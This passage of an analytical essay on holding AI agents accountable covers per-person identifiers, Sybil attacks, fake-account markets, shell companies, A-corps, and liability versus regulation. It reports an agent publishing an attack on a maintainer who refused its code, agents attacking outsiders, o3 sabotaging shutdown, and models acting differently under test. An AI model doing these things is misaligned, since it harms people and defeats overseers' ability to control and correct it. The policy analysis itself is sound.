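ignoring mistakes and assuming a large community. If a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to cheat newcomers about 58% of the time.

The average player then gets 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*) points per round, or about 0.95, instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better. The community can't trust newcomers until they misbehave, because anyone who misbehaves will keep returning as a newcomer.

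Whether a 5% loss is modest depends on the stakes. With the same turnover, a rule that established players cheat newcomers every time would deter cheating only when the gain is at most about 1.7 points. An agent that behaves well in a thousand small bookings and then steals from one large one could gain far more. To prevent this, newcomers would need to pay dues for many rounds, or the community would have to limit what they can do. Friedman and Resnick find that starting newcomers on small transactions is less efficient in their model than making them pay established players. But every meeting in the model has the same stakes, so the model leaves out the main benefit of a limit, which is preventing a large theft by a newcomer.

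Charging for identifiers doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones. A fee large enough to deter rich players from cheating would be worth more than 100 points to a poor player, who can earn only about 10 points by staying for ten rounds. The fee would therefore exclude honest poor players. Earlier examples showed that deposits have a similar drawback.

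### One identifier per person

Friedman and Resnick propose giving each person a single identifier that can't be replaced, without revealing who the person is. A trusted intermediary checks that the applicant hasn't had one before. The applicant sends a letter containing a new identifier in a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The intermediary signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. The intermediary knows that this person has an identifier, but not which one. Cryptography can do the same electronically. Other players distrust anyone without such an identifier, so everyone gets one, and full cooperation becomes possible again.

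Each identifier covers one "arena", such as a group of support forums. If all hotel sites formed a single arena, the other sites could turn away an operator banned for fraud on one. Separate arenas protect privacy better, but they let a fraudster start over once in each.

The proposal also counters Sybil attacks, where one party poses as many. An attacker who can easily create new identities can get around any rule that applies per account. In an earlier example, a company's agent could cancel up to $20,000 of bookings without a person's approval. With five identities, the company could cancel $100,000. An attacker can also use fake identities to outvote real people, fill a site with false reviews, or vouch for one another. Somebody used to have to write all the messages for these accounts, but one operator can now use AI agents to give each of a hundred accounts a different voice.

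*Personhood credentials* (2024) describes a modern version of the idea. An issuer gives each eligible person at most one credential, which the person uses to create a separate pseudonym for each service. Services can't link the pseudonyms to one another. If a person had to attach their pseudonym to every agent they ran on a site, banning that pseudonym would cover all the agents. But the limit applies to each issuer separately, so a person who qualifies with ten issuers might get ten credentials. Issuers could prevent this by comparing their records, or a site could accept credentials from only one issuer.

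Makridis (2026) similarly argues in *Verified pseudonymity as governance technology* that accountability depends less on public names than on lasting reputations and credible sanctions. This holds for sanctions such as exclusion, but a hotel seeking compensation still needs a name.

Permanent identifiers also make wrongful bans much more serious, because an innocent operator banned for what a thief did with its key can't start again under a new identity. A system that uses them therefore needs appeals and a way to replace stolen keys. Punishments can also be short, as they are in Friedman and Resnick's model, since nobody can escape them by changing names.

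### What false identities cost

Many websites try to limit accounts by sending a code to a phone number. Companies with thousands of SIM cards sell the use of their numbers to people who want to open fake accounts. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* reports average prices for the year to July 2025.

| Country of the phone number | Price of one verification |
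|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

At the American price, a thousand verifications cost $260, or 26 cents each. If losing an account costs its owner only that 26 cents and the site detects half of all offences, a ban deters only offences worth less than 13 cents to the owner.

When the researchers tried to verify fake American Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with phone numbers from one large seller and over 90% with numbers from another. Much of the difference came from whether the seller used physical SIM cards or virtual numbers, which websites can recognise more easily.

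Sellers of phone verification codes offer them for OpenAI, cloud providers, online banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, according to the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index's *Methodology*. A bank will normally ask for identity documents as well, but a code may be all an operator needs to open an email account or use some AI services.

Regulation seems able to raise the price of verifying a fake account. The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules requiring buyers to show photo ID. Even so, a Japanese verification costs less than a sandwich. Police can also shut down sellers. iTnews' *Euro cops take down cybercrime network with 49 million fake accounts* reports that in October 2025 police arrested seven people and dismantled a service behind almost 50 million fake accounts.

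Accounts with a history cost more than new ones. RNWY, a vendor's blog and so a weak source, lists prices of $0.20 to $0.30 for new Twitter accounts and $50 to over $500 for accounts from 2012 to 2019. It cites the security firm CloudSEK for prices of $1,200 to $2,000 for accounts with Twitter's gold badge for verified organisations. If these prices are roughly right, buyers value age and verification, but they can also avoid a waiting period by buying an older account, and a reputation deters fraud much less if its owner can sell it.

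Some sellers offer stolen accounts. In other cases, a real person passes the identity check and then rents out the account. Banning the account punishes its original owner, who is either a victim of theft or someone who may have wanted only the rent. An issuer could ask for a new face scan before each large transaction. This would stop many thieves, but not a renter who can get the owner to do the scan.

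### Shell companies and paid nominees

A limit of one identifier per person works poorly for companies, because one person can set up many companies. A shell company exists mainly on paper, but its registration papers are genuine, so an issuer that checked only those papers would accept it. The issuer also has to find out which human controls the company.

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested how easily a customer could get a shell company without revealing their identity. They posed as consultants and emailed firms that set up companies for clients. According to EGAP's *The Truth Behind Anonymous Shell Companies*, they sent 7,456 emails from 21 invented people to 3,771 firms in 180 countries. International standards required the firms to identify their customers. In 48% of the replies, the firms didn't ask for proper identification, and in 22% they didn't ask for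 any identity documents.

Allred, Findley and colleagues found in *Anonymous shell companies* that firms in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, complied significantly less often than those in tax havens or developing countries. A booking site that trusted company papers from rich countries and rejected those from small islands might therefore favor the less reliable ones. EGAP suggests that compliance depends heavily on how closely governments supervise the firms.

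The replies were offers, and some firms might have asked for documents before completing a sale. The first emails were sent in 2011 and 2012, and many countries have since tightened their rules. The experiment is therefore better evidence that written rules requiring identity checks can fail than of how many firms would fail the test today.

An operator can also pay a nominee, someone who lends their name as a company's director or owner. Suppose the travel company's real owner finds a student with $2,000 in reachable assets to act as its registered owner, and the law holds the registered owner liable for the agent. With a 10% yearly chance of an accident and a 0.72 chance of being sanctioned for it, the student expects to lose $144 a year, so a $150 fee is enough to persuade them if they consider only the money. The issuer has met the student, checked a genuine passport and recorded the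 registered owner's name correctly. The hotels can therefore trace the agent to the student, but they can recover only $2,000.

The law can hold whoever actually controls the agent liable and punish nominees who hide that person. A nominee may then lead investigators to the real operator, unless the two dealt only through anonymous messages. Limiting each person to one identifier would also help, because each nominee could serve only once and the operator would have to keep finding new people, each of whom could become a witness. Nominees who needed the identifier for their own work would demand a higher fee, but operators could still recruit people who never expected to use one.

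### Agents with no owner left

Every sanction described so far depends on somebody wanting to keep the agent's standing or avoid losing money over its mistakes. But an operator may die, go out of business or forget that an agent is running. The agent could continue until its server contract or its money runs out, and longer if it can earn money and rent servers itself. MJ Rathbun had an owner, but for several days it was effectively ownerless. Shambaugh publicly asked people who ran OpenClaw agents to check whether it was theirs, according to his post in the AI Incident Database.

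Revoking an ownerless agent's credential doesn't deter anyone, but it can still block the agent from services that check credentials. Credentials could expire every month unless a living person renewed them, so an abandoned agent would lose access even if nobody noticed it. The company hosting the agent could likewise require a person to renew the server rental each month. None of these measures would stop a copy running on a computer whose owner didn't know it was there.

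Copying and merging also make it harder to tell who last owned an agent. AI Frontiers describes a workshop's view that every agent's ID should record which agents it came from, whether it lasts 20 milliseconds or 20 years. With such a record, a court could hold the last known operator liable for an abandoned agent and its copies. An operator who expected this would have a reason to switch the agent off before abandoning it. If the operator had died or gone bankrupt, victims would need to recover damages from insurance or from a company that kept the agent running.

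### Can services just refuse agents without credentials?

A website that turns away agents without credentials protects itself only from what they would do there, and anonymous operators can still send their agents elsewhere. Matplotlib refused MJ Rathbun's code, and the attack on Shambaugh followed from that refusal. The agent published the attack on its own website, where neither Shambaugh nor matplotlib could refuse anything. To protect Shambaugh, the company hosting that website would have had to demand a credential, and so would every other host the agent might have turned to.

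A service also has to recognise an agent before it can refuse one. MJ Rathbun was fairly open about being an AI, but another agent could claim to be a person and use the same web form. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that current login and logging systems assume an identifiable human is behind each action. To close this gap, a site would also have to make human visitors prove that they are human. Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* predicts that the web will move in that direction and that such proof will shape who can speak and trade online. The requirement would burden people with good reasons for anonymity, among others.

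A site may still profit from admitting operators without credentials, even when some of them harm other people. In the earlier invented example, 950 honest operators and 400 harmful ones had no credential. Suppose each honest operator earns the site $100 a year, while each harmful one costs the site $150 and other people $1,000. Refusing them all would spare other people $400,000, but the site would give up $95,000 to save $60,000, so it keeps admitting them. Making the site liable for part of the harm to others could change its decision. A cheap credential could too, because most honest operators would then get one and the site would lose little by refusing operators without one.

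But if anyone can easily get a credential, even under a false name, a banned operator can return with a new one. The site needs a credential that is easy for an honest operator to get once but very hard for a banned operator to replace. Friedman and Resnick's single identifier was meant to do this, but whether it works depends on how well issuers detect shell companies, nominees and repeat applicants.

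Large platforms might also refuse agents in order to hinder competitors. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) argues that independent agents could help people find better deals and avoid manipulative website designs. A shopping platform therefore has a reason to keep such agents out, and could blame their credentials. The AI AGENT Act, the proposal for registering consumer agents, would have the standards agency NIST identify or develop open methods for checking an agent's identity and registration, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Common methods would make it harder for a platform to invent a technical excuse for refusing an agent.

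Refusal works best where an agent can't do the harm without the service's cooperation. A hotel can refuse any bulk cancellation that lacks a valid credential, and a bank can do the same with a large payment, without knowing whether a person or an agent sent the request. Both can still let anyone look up room prices or opening hours, since a stranger can do little damage that way. The hotel could also let an honest newcomer without a credential cancel a single room after confirming by phone, which takes a few minutes. An attacker with a thousand identities would have to make a thousand calls, which would be a deterrent unless the attacker's agents could make them.

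## Harm that an operator's liability does not prevent

Suppose the travel company is easy to find, has $1 million, is in the same city as the hotels and always pays for the harm its agent does. It therefore hires the $5,000 approver. Its agent still has a 2% chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss, but liability hasn't failed if any further precaution would cost more than it saved. Liability fails when even an operator like this one skips a precaution worth its cost, or runs an agent that does more harm than good.

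### Surprise, scale and speed

An operator can respond only to risks it knows about. The approver prevents $8,000 of expected harm a year, but a company that thinks the risk is half its true size expects an approver to prevent only $4,000, so it doesn't hire one. Few travel companies could estimate the risk even that accurately. Some failures are also hard to foresee, as when agents in the UK AI Security Institute's hacking exercises attacked outsiders. Under a negligence rule, a court may excuse a company for harm that no careful company would have foreseen.

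Even a rich operator can't pay for a large enough disaster. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs an agent in a chemical plant, with a one in 100,000 chance each year of an accident costing $50 billion. The expected harm is $500,000 a year. But the company can't lose more than $1 billion, so it expects to pay only $10,000 a year, and so it wouldn't spend $100,000 on a precaution that removed the risk.

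Some harm is irreversible even though it is limited in scale. If an agent orders the wrong drug and a patient dies, damages can't compensate the patient. The threat of damages can still make a hospital careful if they are high enough. But courts often base damages for a death largely on lost earnings, which may be very low for a retired person. An additional fine could bring the total to a level that makes the hospital careful.

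An agent can also do harm faster than people can react. If the travel agent wrongly cancels one $300 booking per second, it does $1 million of damage in 56 minutes. After that, the company has no money left, so further cancellations cost it nothing. Even if the issuer revoked the agent's credential at once, a booking site that updated its copy of the revocation list once a day might accept another 24 hours of cancellations, worth almost $26 million. When accidents happen more slowly, a company can pay for a small one and fix the problem before a large one, but here the first complaint might arrive after thousands of cancellations. OpenAI did not learn of its own agents' attack on Hugging Face until days later.

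### Why punish the AI as well?

Arbel and colleagues think accountability requires thin identity, which links an AI's actions to a human or company. But they expect this to solve only a small share of the problems, even when the owner is solvent and within reach, so they also want thick identity, which identifies the AI itself as an actor with stable, coherent goals.

Arbel and colleagues' main analogy is a Walmart employee who goes on a killing spree. It would be perverse if the law could punish only Walmart, which may have had no way of knowing what the employee planned, while the employee knew and could have chosen not to kill anyone. Arbel and colleagues think the owner of an AI agent is often in Walmart's position. The agent's goals come from its training data, two later kinds of training, the provider's instructions, the user's request and whatever it encounters while working. Nobody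 fully controls this combination of influences, and monitoring every decision would cost more than the agent is worth.

They therefore want sanctions that make it harder for the AI to achieve its own goals. These sanctions work only if they reach the right AI. In their example, Anna and Betty are identical twins, and Anna always gets the blame. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is happy as long as either of them succeeds, a court has to punish both.

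It is unclear which of these cases copies of an AI resemble. Arbel and colleagues cite an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model, sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. It resisted less when the instructions referred to shutting down "the machine" instead of "yourself". Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when told that the machine held their only copy. This is some evidence that a model's behaviour can depend on whether other copies survive, but changing a few words in an instruction can change its behaviour for many reasons.

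### How an algorithmic corporation would work

Arbel and colleagues call their proposed AI-run company an "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp. For the travel agent, it would work as follows.

1. The travel company's human owners register an A-corp and disclose that they own it. A sale of the A-corp takes effect only when the public register records it.
2. The owners give one AI, the manager, a private key that controls the A-corp. A national registry publishes the matching public key.
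3. The manager issues limited permissions to other AIs. One may read bookings, for instance, while another may spend up to $100.
4. The A-corp makes a contract or spends money only when an AI presents a valid certificate. The hotel checks it against the registry and refuses anything outside the permission.
5. The A-corp owns its money and pays for the computing power its AIs run on. If it causes harm, the hotel can sue it and a court can seize its assets. It can't escape by blaming one of its AIs, because the law recognises only the A-corp.

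The public record of owners covers thin identity.

The argument for thick identity depends on AIs needing computing power, and usually money, to achieve any goal. A manager that gives broad permissions to an AI with different goals may lose both. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one that must book a flight to Istanbul and one that must book a flight to Copenhagen. If the Istanbul copy holds the key, it might let the other research taxis to the airport but not buy plane tickets. It would share full control only with AIs it trusted to want the same things.

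Managers will sometimes trust the wrong AI. Arbel and colleagues expect the resulting A-corps to waste their money and fail, leaving the A-corps whose AIs work towards common goals. A court could then sanction an A-corp without deciding how many AIs it contains.

### Would losing money deter an AI?

The A-corp is an ingenious way to avoid counting AIs, but it works only if the A-corp's future affects what the AIs in charge do now. An agent whose only goal is to finish a 20-minute task has no reason to act differently because a court might seize its assets in two years. Arbel and colleagues offer an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal incentives, but a model that takes account of a fine in a short simulation may not do so when the fine is far off and its task is nearly done.

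An A-corp can also have too little money to pay for the harm it causes. If the travel agent's A-corp has $30,000, a rational manager will do without the approver, just as a human owner with $30,000 would. Competition doesn't solve this, because it removes A-corps that run out of money, and one that hides its harms or leaves others to pay for them may do very well. Even when others in the market learn from a failure, that failure may have harmed people.

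The certificate is most useful when somebody can refuse to deal with an AI that lacks one. An agent that breaks into a computer doesn't need the victim's agreement, so it doesn't have to show a certificate. Arbel and colleagues accept that market pressure won't protect strangers or stop deception. They want the law to eventually require registration, make businesses check certificates and punish fakes. An unregistered agent would then struggle to buy computing power, though it might still steal some.

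Arbel and colleagues also reply to three objections. The first is that AIs don't want or fear anything. They claim only that AIs act as if they had goals, and their argument doesn't depend on whether AIs feel anything. The second is that an AI might behave well until it is powerful enough to turn on people, and that an A-corp would help it gather resources. They answer that the law could watch and seize those resources, that a legal way to gain more would make rebellion less attractive, and that other A-corps would have reasons to help stop a rogue one. The third is that A-corps might come to control much of the economy. They answer that governments could tax them, restrict them and redistribute the money.

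The second reply is the weakest. The threat of losing its assets would no longer deter an AI that could seize power, and A-corps with similar models might fail together. The paper says it will address "catastrophic one-shot harms" but never does so directly. A court can't take an A-corp's money in time to prevent a one-time disaster.

### Must a human be in charge?

Argentina's government has proposed something similar. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog article by the three scholars behind the A-corp, reports that the government sent Congress a bill on 29 May 2026 for "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would be liable, with its assets, for harm its agents cause. The historian Yuval Noah Harari objected that corporate personhood would give AI wide access to financial, economic and political systems. The three scholars reply that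 agents are entering those systems anyway, and that registration and revocable credentials would make them easier to control. But they criticise the bill for providing no key system or disclosure of owners, without which a victim may not be able to tell which company's agent caused the harm.

In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues instead that legal personhood is neither necessary nor sufficient. For two thousand years, non-human legal persons such as Roman associations, corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have acted through human officeholders who can be questioned, prosecuted and replaced. An A-corp has human owners, but they may know nothing about its decisions. The law could also require a human director, but a director responsible for ten thousand agents might not know much more. The law professor Lynn LoPucki would ban companies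 run by algorithms, expecting criminals to find them especially useful.

Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that attributing an AI's conduct to people serves the practical purposes of personhood without giving the AI legal status. They propose a list of factors for deciding when to treat that conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose. These factors could help a court decide whether the travel company committed fraud through its agent, but the approach doesn't address the claim that the agent itself needs an incentive.

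Arbel and colleagues attribute the main opposing view to the law professor Jack Balkin, who argued that the key question is how to divide rights and duties among human beings when AI causes harm. In one version of their paper, they present this as the only key question, but in another they omit the word "only". Balkin limited the point to this early stage of the technology. The abstract of his *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015) on Balkinization also describes the behaviour of AI systems as "emergent" and warns that people may be unable to predict it.

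In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that because current AI agents don't have intentions as humans do, a rule that requires intent could let the companies using them escape liability. Ayres and Balkin would instead judge these companies by objective standards. In copyright cases, for example, they would ask whether an AI company had made sufficient efforts to reduce the risk of infringement, rather than examine each output.

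The Walmart analogy also gives A-corps weaker support than it first appears to, because a developer can retrain, test and withdraw a model, whereas Walmart can't change an employee's character. Holding the developer liable therefore gives an incentive to the party most able to change the AI's goals. Developers can't yet change those goals reliably, which is the strongest argument for also sanctioning the AI. But if training can't make an AI avoid harm, it may not make the AI respond sensibly to lawsuits either.

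### Liability or rules before deployment?

A regulator can require safeguards without waiting for an accident or knowing an agent's goals. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four factors that determine whether liability or regulation is better, and these apply roughly to agents too.

| Factor | Liability works better when | Rules work better when |
|---|---|---|
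| Who knows the risk | Operators know more than the regulator | The regulator knows more than operators |
| Ability to pay | The operator can pay for the worst accident | The worst accident would bankrupt the operator |
| Chance of escaping suit | Victims notice the harm and can prove who caused it | Victims don't notice, can't prove it or lose too little to sue |
| Administrative cost | Accidents and lawsuits are rare | One cheap check covers many operators |

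Liability has an advantage over a uniform rule when operators differ in ways that a regulator can't see. Suppose 500 travel companies face the usual 10% risk of an accident and another 500 face only 2%, and an approver would prevent four-fifths of accidents at both kinds. Hiring an approver would produce a net gain of $3,000 a year at each high-risk company and a net loss of $3,400 at each low-risk one, so a rule that made all 1,000 hire one would lose $200,000 a year overall. If the companies knew their own risks and always paid for accidents, liability would lead only the high-risk ones to hire approvers, for a net gain of $1.5 million a year.

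Knowledge of an agent's risks is split between its operator and its developer. The travel company knows which accounts its agent can use, while the developer knows more about how often the model fails. Perhaps neither knows how the agent will behave in an untested situation. A regulator could require developers to test models and publish the results before release, and leave operators liable for the access they grant. The regulator shouldn't rely on those tests alone, since models can behave differently when their inputs look like a test.

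When an accident could bankrupt any operator, regulators have to rely mainly on rules to prevent it. A regulator could forbid the chemical plant's agent from opening certain valves, or require a separate safety system that the agent can't alter. Shavell also notes that a tax based on expected harm doesn't require the operator to be able to pay for the accident itself. The plant's owner could easily pay a tax of $500,000 a year, but someone would first have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened.

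Victims are less likely to sue over harm they cannot see. A hotel notices when forty guests arrive without a booking, but a job applicant may never learn that an agent misread their CV. Inspectors could find such errors by sampling the agent's decisions. Harm that spreads within minutes requires automatic monitoring. A booking site could pause any agent that tries to cancel more than 40 bookings in an hour, until a person lets it continue. At $300 a booking, that would limit the damage to $12,000, rather than over $1 million an hour.

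Liability creates administrative costs only after harm occurs, which is an advantage when accidents are rare. If 1,000 careful travel companies have 20 accidents a year and each leads to a lawsuit costing $20,000, the lawsuits cost $400,000. Inspecting every company at $500 each would cost $500,000. But if the companies all rent the same agent, a regulator might be able to test its main weaknesses once for much less.

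Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, finds that using liability and regulation together is generally better than relying on either alone. Suppose a rule limits the damage from a bulk cancellation to $50,000. An ordinary travel company then has no reason to hire an approver, who would prevent only $4,000 of expected harm. At a company whose agent fails twice as often, an approver would prevent $8,000, so liability still gives that company a reason to hire one. The regulator doesn't have to know which companies' agents fail more often. This works only if following the rule doesn't exempt a company from liability.

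Some rules could apply directly to the agent's conduct. *Law-Following AI* (2025) proposes designing agents to obey human laws. A developer could train an agent to refuse to hack even when hacking would help it finish a task. Such training would be useful even if the agent had no assets and faced no threat of punishment, though someone would still have to test whether it worked.

### Fewer agents, with less power

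Liability can prevent harm even when an operator can't predict or correct its agent's mistakes. Suppose the travel company could use agents for four jobs, worth $10,000, $6,000, $3,000 and $1,000 a year. Each agent causes $4,000 of expected harm that no precaution can prevent. Under strict liability, the company uses agents only for the first two jobs, for a net benefit of $8,000. Under negligence, it pays for none of this harm, so it uses all four, and the net benefit falls to $4,000.

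An operator can also limit what its agent may do, even if it hasn't foreseen a particular mistake. A company that doesn't know why its agent might cancel bookings can still deny it access to the cancellation system. It can also buy a safer agent. If one agent has a 10% yearly chance of causing a $100,000 loss and another has a 3% chance, a company that always pays for the loss should be willing to spend up to $7,000 a year more for the safer one. Developers then have a reason to compete on safety, if customers can see reliable test results.

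This indirect pressure is too weak for the chemical plant. If the agent saves its owner $50,000 a year, the owner will keep running it, because the owner expects to pay only $10,000 a year for a risk that costs society $500,000. Even perfect tracing and guaranteed enforcement wouldn't change that decision, but a rule against giving the agent control of the plant could.
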